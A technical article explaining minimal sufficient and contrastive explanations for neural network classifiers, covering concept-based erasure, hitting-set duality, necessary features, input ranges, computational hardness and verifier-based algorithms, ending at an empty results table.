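# Minimal sufficient and contrastive explanations of neural network classifications in terms of concepts

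## Why a classification is explained by sets of concepts

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "ship", "truck" or "deer". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which calculate the class using millions of numbers learned from labelled pictures. Nobody writes down a rule for telling ships from trucks, and reading the numbers does not reveal one. Explainable AI is the field that tries to find reasons for a network's outputs. One family of methods gives the reason as a small set of facts. A sufficient explanation is a set of facts that, if held fixed, keeps the classification the same. A contrastive explanation is a set of facts that, if changed, can change the classification. The facts may be about pixels or about concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as "harbour", "forest" or "wheels".

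### Encoder, head and concept

A classifier of this sort has an encoder, which turns the image into a fixed-length vector of numbers called the embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into a class. The embedding has 4,096 numbers in VGG19, an older network, and 512 in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Nearly all the computation happens in the encoder. The head is usually a single layer that computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers for each class and picks the class with the highest total.

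Geometrically, an embedding is an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Much of the work on concepts relies on the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent a concept as a direction in that space. This direction is the concept vector, and the concept's strength in a picture is how far the embedding points along it. Strength is negative when the embedding points away from the concept. Researchers obtain the vectors from example pictures or from text. Authors define "concept" differently. Here it means a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning a human has defined, as in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), unless a method departs from that definition. The linear representation hypothesis may fail for some concepts. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, warn that the intermediate layers of a network rarely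 line up with features such as "pointy ears", and that the representations can be highly entangled.

### Two questions about a photograph of a ship

The question "Why did the classifier answer 'ship'?" can mean two things. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) distinguishes between asking which minimal aspects of the input guarantee the decision and asking which minimal changes to the input would lead to a different decision.

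Suppose a photograph shows a ship at a quay in a bay, and the classifier correctly labels it "ship". The set {harbour} is a sufficient explanation if the head still outputs "ship" whenever "harbour" keeps its strength in this embedding, no matter which other concepts we erase. Suppose {bay} is sufficient too. The label then stays the same as long as either concept keeps its strength, so a contrastive explanation, which is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the label, must contain both. The smallest one this photograph could have is {harbour, bay}.

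*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports both sufficient and contrastive explanations for real ship photographs. One of the sufficient explanations is {harbour}. One of the contrastive explanations is {bay, countryside}, where "bay" has positive strength and "countryside" negative. Erasing this pair removes the bay and the embedding's tendency to point away from countryside, and the two erasures together change the class. Under the strict definitions, if "harbour" alone guaranteed the class, erasing "bay" and "countryside" would not change it. The two explanations must therefore belong to different photographs, which means that different pictures of ships get their label for different reasons.

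### What a score for each feature leaves out

The more familiar explanations give every feature a number. In a gradient heatmap, a high value at a pixel means that a small change there would affect the output a lot. TCAV, a 2018 method that later work still builds on, measures the same kind of sensitivity for concept vectors instead of pixels. Canizales and colleagues object that sensitivity does not show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for the output. The objection seems right, because sensitivity describes the effect of small changes to the picture, whereas both questions about the ship concern what happens when concepts stay fixed or are removed entirely. A ranked list also has no natural cut-off, so the reader cannot tell whether the top entry is enough or the top forty are needed.

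*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that classifies pictures as "emperor penguin" or "royal penguin". The network compares parts of a picture with prototypes, which are stored pieces of training images, and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a class. The prototypes have no names in the network, but they are named below to help the reader. By design, the network's explanation for its answer consists of the prototypes with the highest similarity.

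| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, picture A | Similarity, picture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total, emperor against royal** | | | **47 to 115** | **137 to 115** |

The network classifies picture A as "royal penguin", and the one-concept explanation is the royal beak. Picture B has exactly the same beak, which is again the top concept, but the network classifies it as "emperor penguin". Since the same explanation fits both pictures, the beak alone cannot have determined the class.

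With the same numbers, a set of concepts gives a better explanation. If the royal beak is fixed at 8 and the neck patch at 3, the other three prototypes can take any similarity from 0 to 3, because nothing outside a top-two list can score higher than its weaker entry. Even in the worst case, "royal" still scores higher, 95 to 81. The neck patch is evidence for the rival class, so a ranking by support for "royal" would have put it near the bottom, but it belongs in the explanation because its similarity is so low.

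Shapley values are the most prominent scores of this kind. They come from game theory and divide the output among the features by averaging what each one adds across many combinations of the others. A series of papers compares them with minimal sufficient explanations, where a feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one such explanation. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a small decision tree in which feature 1 has the largest Shapley value, although it is irrelevant and plays no part in changing the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that relevant features can have a score of exactly zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

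These are existence proofs about constructed functions, and they do not show how often the same problem occurs with image classifiers. They also take the sufficient set as the standard. A Shapley value correctly gives an average contribution, but it should not be read as the reason for the decision.

Erasing one concept at a time and watching the output comes closer, because it tests the effect of actually removing a concept. It still fails on the ship at the quay. The classification remains "ship" whether "harbour" or "bay" is erased, so neither concept appears to matter, although the decision may depend entirely on the two of them. The test also cannot detect two concepts that guarantee the class only as a pair. Canizales and colleagues give this as the main limit of earlier erasure work, and it is the best argument for searching over sets.

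This kind of redundancy is common, at least for regions of an image. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) looks for minimal sets of regions that preserve at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence when the rest of the image is blurred. It follows Shitole and colleagues, who found in 2021 that a single image often has several such sets.

### Why pixels are a poor unit

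A sufficient set can consist of pixels instead of concepts, in which case any image that contains exactly those pixels gets the same class. Soria and colleagues accept that such an explanation is correct but doubt that people can use it, because pixels are how the model takes in the problem and people reason with larger things. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), which finds the pixels that are enough for the answer "ladybug", explicitly does not claim that its explanations are more interpretable than others. Proofs about pixels also usually rely on general-purpose solvers, and the problems are so hard that this method struggles with networks of realistic size.

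Superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture, are a compromise. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), they reduce thousands of pixels to a few hundred units that match human perception better. However, a patch still identifies only a location in the image. If the patch that matters is on the quay, the reader has to guess whether the cranes, the water or just the grey colour affected the classification.

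The argument for explaining a classification with a set of pixels is that such an explanation doesn't assume the network uses properties people have words for. An explanation in terms of concepts can mention only those on its list, the concept vocabulary, so it misses anything else the network relies on.

Erasing a concept from an image's embedding can change the classification even when removing it from the picture does not. Canizales and colleagues took concepts from their contrastive explanations, which had changed the class when erased from the embedding, and used an image-generating model to remove them from the pictures themselves. In ship photographs, for example, the model removed the sea and the freight, leaving white, dirt or grass in place of the water. Across all the classes tried, 96% of the edited images kept their original label, because the removed concepts were still present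 in the embeddings with positive strength. The researchers infer that encoders fill in concepts from context, so the embedding of a ship on grass still includes some sea. Alternatively, the vector for "sea" may partly respond to ships. In either case, a concept explanation describes the embedding and doesn't reliably predict how editing the picture would affect the classification.

### Two lines of work

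Logic-based explanation treats a classifier as a function from inputs to classes, which logical formulas can describe even when the classifier works with numbers internally. Darwiche illustrates this with a pregnancy classifier that computes a probability from three test results and answers "yes" from 0.90 upwards. Three yes-or-no tests allow only eight inputs, so a formula can capture the classifier's decisions exactly. A minimal sufficient explanation is then what logicians call a prime implicant, a condition that guarantees the formula but no longer does so if weakened. It is also called an abductive explanation, after abduction, the inference from an observation to something that would account for it. Canizales and colleagues trace this branch to papers of 2019 and 2020 by Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska, João Marques-Silva and, in 2020, Nicholas Asher, who also worked out how sufficient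 and contrastive explanations determine one another. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) treats explanations of single inputs alongside explanations that hold over a whole domain, and adds versions that need to hold only with some probability. The strength of logic-based explanation is its guarantee, but when the input is an image, the features it uses have mostly been pixels.

Concept-based explanation instead started with terms that people could understand. TCAV, by Been Kim and colleagues, trained a linear classifier to detect a concept inside the network and used its coefficients as the concept's direction. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* describes the TCAV score as the share of images for which moving along that direction raises the network's score for a given class. Later researchers, including Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues in 2022 and Nora Belrose and colleagues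 in 2023, developed ways to erase a concept from the network's internal vectors. Erasing a concept provides evidence about cause, which measuring sensitivity does not. But these methods tested concepts one at a time and gave no guarantee about combinations.

Papers of 2025 and 2026 joined the two, and they differ in what they use instead of pixels. Soria and colleagues, in November 2025, built sufficient explanations out of similarities to prototypes, and concede that prototypes have no direct link to human concepts. Hoarau and colleagues, in June 2026, did without prototypes and applied prime implicants to the neurons just before the final layer. They call each neuron a concept, whether or not anyone can name it, and show the reader a heatmap of the pixels behind the chosen neurons. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), from the same month, starts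 from a model that classifies by concept scores, so a prime implicant is a minimal set of concepts whose scores settle the prediction however the other scores change. Canizales and colleagues work with ordinary trained classifiers and concepts that are English words. Their version is the closest to the ship example, and it is the one that raises the question of whether a direction in the embedding stands for the word attached to it.

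### From one image to a behaviour

An explanation of one image may not apply to others. Somebody who wants to know whether a classifier can recognise ships, or why it keeps mistaking trucks for cars, needs reasons that recur across images. Canizales and colleagues therefore explain behaviours, which are groups of images that the model treats alike. They study two kinds: all images of one class that the model gets right, such as the deer it labels "deer", and all images of one class that it mistakes for another, such as the trucks it labels "car". They compute the minimal explanations for each image in the group and count how many images share each one, treating "road" with positive strength and "road" with negative strength as different. All the classifiers in the study were right more than 85% of the time, so the groups of errors are small. A typical one had fewer than 100 images, while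 groups of correct answers had as many as 700.

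## Definitions of minimal sufficient and contrastive explanations

A classifier with three yes-or-no inputs is small enough to check every definition by hand. Suppose a head receives the concepts "harbour", "boat" and "water", counts each as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and outputs "ship" when

4·harbour + 2·boat + 2·water > 3.5

and "not ship" otherwise. In the photograph all three concepts are present, so the total is 8 and the output is "ship".

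In the general definitions, N is the set of features, which may be concepts, pixels or medical tests, and X is the set of all possible inputs. The classifier κ assigns the class c = κ(v) to v, the input whose classification needs explaining. The value of feature i in an input x is xᵢ. In the example, N has three members and X has eight.

### Sufficient sets

A set S of features is sufficient if

∀x ∈ X: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) → κ(x) = c

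The symbol ∀ means "for every", and the arrow means "implies". Every input that agrees with v on the features in S gets the class c, whatever values the other features take. The features outside S are free. A minimal sufficient explanation is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it:

S is sufficient, and ∀S′ ⊊ S: S′ is not sufficient

where S′ ⊊ S means that S′ lacks at least one member of S.

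In the ship example, {harbour} is sufficient because its 4 points exceed 3.5 even without the boat and the water. {boat} is not sufficient because the total falls to 2 without the other two concepts. {boat, water} is sufficient with 4 points, and neither concept is enough alone. {harbour, boat} is also sufficient, but it is not minimal because it contains {harbour}. The minimal sufficient explanations are therefore {harbour} and {boat, water}.

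*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives this definition for yes-or-no classifiers and calls the result a PI-explanation, where PI stands for prime implicant. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) arrives at the same sets through abduction, allows integer or real-valued features, and applies the idea to neural networks. Later papers often use "weak abductive explanation" for a sufficient set that may contain unnecessary members.

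### Contrastive sets

A set Y of features is contrastive if

∃x ∈ X: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ Y) and κ(x) ≠ c

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one". Some input differs from v only on features in Y and gets another class. A minimal contrastive explanation has no smaller contrastive set inside it:

Y is contrastive, and ∀Y′ ⊊ Y: Y′ is not contrastive

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) gives an equivalent condition, that Y is contrastive if the features outside Y do not guarantee the class. This version makes the link with sufficient sets easy to see.

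The table covers all eight sets. For this head, the worst case always occurs when the concepts that may change are absent, so one total is enough to answer each question.

| Set | Total if only this set is present | Sufficient? | Total if only this set is absent | Contrastive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0 | no | 8 | no |
| {harbour} | 4 | yes, minimal | 4 | no |
| {boat} | 2 | no | 6 | no |
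| {water} | 2 | no | 6 | no |
| {harbour, boat} | 6 | yes | 2 | yes, minimal |
| {harbour, water} | 6 | yes | 2 | yes, minimal |
| {boat, water} | 4 | yes, minimal | 4 | no |
| All three | 8 | yes | 0 | yes |

The minimal contrastive explanations are {harbour, boat} and {harbour, water}. Removing both the boat and the water does not change the classification, because the harbour alone is sufficient for it.

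A contrastive set in this sense may lead to any other class. The question "why ship and not truck?" names the alternative and needs its own definition, such as those of Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*

Canizales and colleagues carry both definitions over to an ordinary image classifier by treating each concept as a switch. A switch at 1 leaves the concept's strength as it is in the embedding z, and a switch at 0 erases the concept. A set S from a vocabulary of n concepts is sufficient if

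∀b ∈ {0,1}ⁿ: (bⱼ = 1 for all j ∈ S) → head(erase(z, b)) = c

where b lists the positions of the n switches. S is contrastive if some setting that keeps every concept outside S at 1 changes the class. A free concept thus has only two possible values, its strength in this photograph and zero. The guarantee does not extend to embeddings in which a concept is stronger than in the photograph, or half as strong.

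### Subset-minimal and smallest

In these definitions, an explanation is "minimal" if it is subset-minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it is also an explanation. {boat, water} is therefore minimal even though the explanation {harbour} has half as many members. An explanation is smallest, or cardinality-minimal in the literature, if no other explanation has fewer members. Every smallest explanation is subset-minimal, but the converse often fails.

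Shih and colleagues illustrate the gap with a classifier for university admissions. It takes four facts about an applicant: work experience, a first application, a pass in the entrance exam and good grades. It admits anyone whose probability of admission is at least 0.50. An applicant with all four has three minimal sufficient explanations:

- work experience and good grades, which leave the probability at 0.91 even if the other two facts are false;
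- work experience, a first application and a pass in the exam, which leave it at 0.56;
- a first application, a pass in the exam and good grades, which leave it at 0.61.

All three sets guarantee admission, but the pair is the smallest. The pair is also a minimal contrastive explanation, because the probability of admission would drop to 0.006 if this applicant had neither work experience nor good grades, but would stay above 0.50 if only one were missing. So the same set can be both a minimal sufficient and a minimal contrastive explanation, although no set is both for the ship photograph.

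Real data give longer lists of minimal sufficient explanations. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Republican from Democratic members of the US House of Representatives from 16 of their votes. One Republican's classification had 30 minimal sufficient explanations, and the two shortest contained nine votes each. Across all possible voting records, the classifier had 506 such explanations, ranging from nine to 13 votes, and only 35 had nine. A subset-minimal explanation is therefore usually not the shortest, and certainly not the only one. Researchers accept this because a smallest set is much harder to find, and Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva therefore treat subset-minimal explanations as the more practical goal.

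To check that a sufficient set S is subset-minimal, it is enough to try removing each feature individually. Any superset of a sufficient set is also sufficient, because holding more features fixed leaves fewer inputs to check. So if S without feature i is not sufficient, no subset of S that lacks i is sufficient.

### Each family determines the other

The sufficient explanations for the ship, {harbour} and {boat, water}, each share at least one member with both contrastive explanations, {harbour, boat} and {harbour, water}. A set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection is a hitting set of that collection, and it is minimal if no proper subset is also a hitting set. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) states that, in general, the minimal sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive explanations, and the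 minimal contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient ones.

The proof needs two facts. First, Y is contrastive exactly when N∖Y, the set of all features outside Y, is not sufficient. This follows from the formulas, because Y is contrastive when some input that agrees with v outside Y gets a class other than c, and N∖Y is sufficient when every such input gets c. Second, every superset of a sufficient set is sufficient.

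Suppose a sufficient set S shares no member with some contrastive set Y. Then S lies inside N∖Y, so N∖Y is sufficient by the superset fact, and Y is not contrastive by the complement fact. This is a contradiction, so every sufficient set hits every contrastive set, meaning that the two share at least one member. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, then N∖S is contrastive by the complement fact, and S does not hit it. Hence the sufficient sets are exactly the sets that hit every contrastive set. Because every contrastive set contains a minimal one, a set that hits every minimal contrastive set hits all contrastive sets. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore exactly the inclusion-minimal sets that hit every minimal contrastive set, which proves the half of the theorem about minimal sufficient explanations.

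The other half is shorter. Y is contrastive exactly when N∖Y is not sufficient. By the superset fact, that means N∖Y contains no sufficient set, or in other words that every sufficient set has a member in Y. So the contrastive sets are exactly the hitting sets of the sufficient sets, and again the minimal ones agree. ∎

The proof in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) shows only that every sufficient explanation hits every contrastive one. This does not rule out hitting sets that are not sufficient explanations. Excluding them also requires showing that any set that is not sufficient misses at least one contrastive explanation.

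Ignatiev and colleagues derived the theorem in 2020 from older work on diagnosing faulty systems, particularly Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory. They combine the facts about the input with the false statement that the class is not c, which produces a contradiction. A minimal sufficient explanation is a minimal group of facts that contradicts the statement. A minimal contrastive explanation is a minimal group of facts whose deletion removes the contradiction. The result for classifiers follows from Reiter's theory, in which each group of one kind is a minimal hitting set of all the groups of the other kind.

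The duality can also reveal mistakes in handmade lists of explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues use a textbook decision tree that predicts whether a user reads or skips an item. The tree predicts "skips" for any long item and "reads" for a short item in a new thread. For a short item in an old thread, it predicts "reads" only if the author is known. Their instance is a short item by a known author in a new thread, and they list {short, new thread} as its only minimal sufficient explanation. The contrastive explanations are {length} and {thread, author}, because the prediction becomes "skips" if the item is long, or if the thread is old and the author unknown. These have two minimal hitting sets, {length, thread} and {length, author}, so {short, known author} must also be a minimal sufficient explanation. Its omission from their list does not affect their theorem. The tree can be used to check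 the missing explanation, since it predicts "reads" for a short item by a known author in either kind of thread.

A classification can have far more minimal explanations of one kind than of the other. Marques-Silva and colleagues consider m features split into m/2 separate pairs, where each pair is a minimal contrastive explanation. Each minimal sufficient explanation is a minimal hitting set of these pairs, so it contains one feature from each pair, and there are 2^(m/2) of them. With 40 features, there are 20 minimal contrastive explanations and more than a million minimal sufficient ones. Search methods use the duality to find both kinds together, but the duality does not reduce the number of explanations.

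### When a feature is necessary

In the strict sense, a feature is necessary for the class if it belongs to every minimal sufficient explanation. This happens exactly when the feature is a contrastive explanation by itself. People often call all the features in a contrastive explanation necessary, but when there are several, none of them is necessary in this sense. In the ship example, the harbour belongs to both contrastive explanations, yet the network still classifies the photograph as a "ship" without it.

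To see why, suppose {i} is contrastive. By the complement fact, the set of all features except i is not sufficient. No subset of it can be sufficient either, so every sufficient set contains i. Conversely, suppose {i} is not contrastive. Then the set of all features except i is sufficient, so it contains a minimal sufficient explanation, which excludes i.

Raising the threshold of the ship head from 3.5 to 4.5 makes the harbour necessary. The harbour's 4 points alone are no longer enough, and neither are the 4 points from boat and water together. The minimal sufficient explanations become {harbour, boat} and {harbour, water}, and the contrastive ones become {harbour} and {boat, water}. The harbour is necessary for this photograph but may not be for others, because the head could output "ship" for a picture with no harbour if it also gave points for a concept absent from this photograph.

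Ignatiev and colleagues found necessary features in a classifier that separates real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real "6", changing any one of several pixels near the edge changed the class, so every sufficient explanation of that classification must include all of those pixels. The researchers explain that the generator sometimes leaves a few grey pixels at the edges, and the classifier had learned to rely on this defect.

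Darwiche uses "necessary reason" for the whole contrastive set, and reads the set as a statement whose parts are joined by "or". In the original example, one necessary reason is "harbour or boat", and the class is no longer guaranteed if both parts become false. This usage is consistent as long as readers don't take "harbour" alone to be necessary because it appears in the statement.

### What the free features may range over

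In the definition of a sufficient set, "whatever" means that x ranges over all of X. Many methods test a smaller range, and the same set of features can be sufficient over one range but not another, as the ship example shows. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three alternatives to the whole domain: a small ball around the input, a fixed baseline and a probability distribution.

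| Range of the free concepts | Minimal sufficient explanations |
|---|---|
| Whole domain | {harbour}; {boat, water} |
| Ball: each strength moves by at most 0.6 | {harbour}; {boat}; {water} |
| Ball: each strength moves by at most 0.5 | empty set |
| Baseline: every free concept absent | {harbour}; {boat, water} |
| Independent coin flips, failure rate up to 25% | {harbour}; {boat}; {water} |
| Independent coin flips, failure rate up to 40% | empty set |

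Using **the whole domain** as the range gives the strongest claim, because a set of features that is sufficient there is sufficient in every other range. But the whole domain also includes inputs that never occur, such as a harbour without water or, for pixels, three real pixels in a field of noise. Bassan and colleagues warn that such mixtures may be unlike anything in the network's training data. The network's response to them can then make the test misleading, and an explanation may include a feature only to rule out images that no camera would take.

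In the **small ball** case, x ranges only over inputs within a distance ε of v. For the ship, let each concept have a strength between 0 and 1 rather than being present or absent. If every strength may fall by 0.5, the total is still at least 4, so the empty set is sufficient. If every strength may fall by 0.6, the total can drop to 3.2, so the empty set is no longer sufficient, but fixing any one concept is. {boat} alone is sufficient only for ε below 0.75. An explanation of this kind therefore means little without its radius. It establishes only that the class is stable near v, and does not cover images in which a free feature is completely absent.

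With a **fixed baseline**, each free feature takes one prescribed value, zᵢ, so testing a set requires only one input. For text, Bassan and colleagues suggest the mask symbol used to train language models, since it already stands for a missing word. Images have no equally natural choice. Black, grey and blur can all stand for "missing", and they may give different results.

The whole domain and the all-absent baseline give the same results in the table because every concept there favours "ship". They differ if the head also subtracts 3 points for a road and the photograph contains one. The total is then 5, which is still "ship". Against the baseline, {harbour} passes with 4 points. Over the whole domain it fails, because the road may be present while the boat and the water are absent, which leaves 1 point. Harbour, boat and water are now all necessary, since removing any one of them changes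 the class. Against the baseline, {harbour, road} fails although {harbour} passes, so supersets of a passing set no longer always pass, and the duality proof fails. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming a monotone head, one for which restoring an erased concept never turns the original answer into another.

**A probability distribution.** The class only has to survive most of the time. For a distribution D over inputs and a permitted failure rate δ, a set S is δ-sufficient if

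Pr(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ

when x comes from D. The vertical bar means "given that". If each concept is present or absent independently with equal probability, fixing the boat gives "ship" in three cases out of four, so {boat} is δ-sufficient for δ = 0.25. With nothing fixed, five of the eight inputs are ships, and the empty set is δ-sufficient for δ = 0.375 or more.

Shih and colleagues note that an earlier method, Anchors, fits this pattern. An anchor is a part of the input that very probably keeps the label the same when the rest is sampled from a distribution, whereas a strict sufficient explanation does so with probability 1. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2024) describe probabilistic explanations as a shorter alternative to strict ones that are too long for people to take in, but add that computing probabilistic explanations exactly is mostly unrealistic.

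The claim now depends on the data distribution as well as the head. If boats in the data always float on water, {boat} yields "ship" with probability 1, even though the head gives a boat only 2 points, which does not guarantee "ship" by itself.

Adding a fact can also reduce the probability. For example, in a set of 100 photographs, 90 show only a harbour, nine show only a boat on dry land, and one shows all three concepts. The head outputs "ship" for 91 of them, so the empty set is δ-sufficient for δ = 0.1. But it outputs "ship" for only one of the ten photographs with a boat, so {boat} gives a probability of just 0.1 and is not δ-sufficient. Showing that no single member can be removed therefore doesn't prove that a set is subset-minimal, because removing several at once might still leave a δ-sufficient set. The algorithms of Izza and colleagues compute locally minimal sets instead, from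 which no single feature can be removed.

The range of inputs can also be a finite sample. Marques-Silva and colleagues test only inputs whose class is already recorded, so they don't need access to the inside of the model. Their example has four yes-or-no features, all equal to 1 in the input being explained. On a sample of seven inputs, the minimal sufficient explanations are {1} and {2, 4}, the same pattern as for the ship. On all 16 possible inputs, they are {1, 2} and {2, 4}, because there is a counterexample to {1} outside the sample.

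The contrastive sets changed in the opposite direction, from {1, 2} and {1, 4} to {2} and {1, 4}. In general, a contrastive set stays contrastive when the range grows, because a single input with a different class is enough to prove it, though a smaller contrastive set may then appear. A sufficient set must hold for every new input, so it can stop being sufficient. The duality holds inside a ball or a sample because its proof does not depend on which inputs X contains.

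### Counterfactual examples and pertinent negatives

A counterfactual example is a changed input that gets a different class. A contrastive set is a list of the features that change. The two are nearly the same for yes-or-no features, because each feature has only one other value, but they differ when features have more values. Darwiche describes a patient, Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. A small decision tree classifies her as having a certain disease. One minimal contrastive explanation is {weight, blood type}. Her weight could change to "under" or "normal" and her blood type to B, AB or O, but only three of these six combinations change the decision. For example, underweight with type O changes it, while underweight with type AB does not.

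A contrastive explanation therefore guarantees that some change to its features will change the decision, but it does not identify which one. Darwiche's general necessary reasons fix this by listing permitted values as well as features. For Lara, one such reason is "overweight, or blood type A, B or AB". If her diabetes is unchanged, any change that makes this statement false also changes the decision.

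Conversely, every counterfactual example yields a contrastive set, the features on which it differs from v, but that set need not be minimal. Suppose again that the strengths in the ship photograph can take any value from 0 to 1. The nearest input outside "ship", by straight-line distance, lowers the strength of the harbour by 0.75 and those of the boat and the water by 0.375 each. It changes all three concepts, although changing two is enough. A search for the nearest counterfactual tends to spread small changes over many features, whereas the minimality of a contrastive explanation depends only on which features change, not on how far each one moves. Marques-Silva and colleagues note that adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a classifier err, yield contrastive sets in the same way.

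A pertinent negative is something whose absence matters to the classification. The term appears in the title of a 2018 paper by Amit Dhurandhar and colleagues. The logical definitions can express these absences because they treat "absent" as a feature value like any other. In the admissions example, failing the exam and having poor grades are together sufficient for rejection. For the ship, suppose the head subtracts 5 points for a runway, and the photograph has none. The minimal sufficient explanations become {harbour, no runway} and {boat, water, no runway}. Adding a runway would reduce the total from 8 to 3, so {runway} is a contrastive explanation by itself, and the absence of a runway is necessary.

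Erasing concepts cannot show what the head would do if a missing concept were present, because the switches in the definition of Canizales and colleagues can remove a concept but cannot add one. If the embedding has no runway component, erasing "runway" changes nothing. If the embedding points away from "runway", erasure raises the concept's strength to zero, as it does for "countryside" in the ship photographs. This tests only whether the class depends on the embedding pointing away from the concept.

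## Computing minimal explanations over input features

The deletion algorithm finds a minimal sufficient explanation by testing one feature at a time. It starts with every feature fixed at its value in the input. It then frees one feature and uses a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network, to check whether the class can now change. If the class can change, the algorithm fixes the feature again permanently; otherwise, the feature stays free. The algorithm then repeats the test on the next feature.

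In the earlier ship photograph example, the head gives 4 points for a harbour and 2 each for a boat and water, and the total must exceed 3.5. If the algorithm tries to free the harbour first, it succeeds, because the boat and the water still give 4 points. Freeing the boat as well could leave only 2 points, so the algorithm keeps the boat, then keeps the water for the same reason, and the result is {boat, water}. If it tries the boat, then the water and then the harbour, it can free the first two but not the third, and the result is {harbour}.

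One pass guarantees that both results are subset-minimal. The algorithm keeps a feature i only if the current set would be insufficient without it. Later steps only remove features, and every subset of an insufficient set is also insufficient, so the final set would be insufficient without i. The pass takes n verifier calls for an input with n features.

The order in which the algorithm tries the features determines which minimal explanation it finds. Every minimal explanation results from some order, namely one in which the algorithm tries all the features outside that explanation first. Some order therefore leads to a smallest explanation, but there is no efficient way to identify that order in advance.

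Running the procedure in reverse gives a minimal contrastive explanation. It starts with every feature free and fixes them one by one, but leaves a feature free if fixing it would make the class certain. If it tries the features in the order harbour, boat, water, the result for the ship is {harbour, water}.

### Why the smallest set is out of reach

The deletion algorithm needs few calls, but each call can be very slow because searching for an input that changes the class is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case. Finding a smallest sufficient set is even harder. Bassan and colleagues extend earlier results on binary inputs to networks with continuous inputs, and show that the difficulty depends on how the free features are allowed to vary.

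- If the free features take fixed baseline values, finding a smallest set is NP-complete. Someone who guesses the right set can confirm that it is sufficient by running the network once.
- If the free features may take any value in a range, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers widely believe to be harder than NP. Even after a correct guess, somebody still has to rule out every counterexample.
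- If the class only has to survive with a certain probability, the problem is hard for NP^PP, because checking a guess means measuring how large a share of the inputs keeps the class.

Approximating the smallest set is also hard. When the free features cover a range, guaranteeing a set at most n^(1/2−η) times as large as the smallest one is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, for n features and any η > 0. In the other two cases, guaranteeing even a factor of n^(1−η) is NP-hard. The set of all features is already at most n times as large as the smallest non-empty set, so these results rule out almost any useful guarantee from a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

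Bassan and colleagues point out that these worst-case results do not directly limit the running time of heuristics. With a fixed baseline, deletion needs only one run of the network per feature. But adding a feature to a passing set can make the set fail, as in the road example, so a single pass of deletion does not prove that the result is subset-minimal.

### What a verifier does with each call

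*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes how the leading verifiers answer such a call. Each free feature may change by at most ε, so the possible inputs form a box. The verifier passes this box through the layers and calculates a lower bound on the margin, the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. If the bound is positive, no input in the box changes the class.

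If the limit is zero or negative, it may be too crude. Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The crudeness comes from units whose input could be positive or negative. The verifier picks one of these units and calculates a new limit for each case, while also searching for an actual input with a different class. Each round of splitting can double the number of cases, so the verifier returns "unknown" if it runs out of time.

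When the result is "unknown", the algorithm keeps the feature fixed, so the explanation is still sufficient but may include a feature it doesn't need. De Palma and colleagues show this on a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features. Their algorithm frees features 1 to 5, finds a counterexample for feature 6, runs out of time on feature 7, frees feature 8 and runs out of time again on feature 9. The resulting explanation is {6, 7, 9}, in which only feature 6 is certain to be needed.

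### How far verified explanations reach

VeriX was the first well-known method to apply deletion with a verifier to image networks. It calls the verifier once per feature. Its successor, VeriX+, tries to free a batch of features with one call and halves the batch if that fails. According to De Palma and colleagues, such methods can compute subset-minimal explanations for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. For larger networks, they return sufficient sets that may be far from minimal.

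FaVeX, the algorithm of De Palma and colleagues, saves time in three ways. It begins with batches of features, but switches to single features once a batch of one feature has failed. It reuses the case splits of the previous call, since consecutive calls differ by only about one feature. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to being one in the previous search, and changes only the new feature. On small networks, these changes make it up to 16 times faster than batches alone. The table gives its results on MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits.

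| Network | ReLUs | Largest change ε | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
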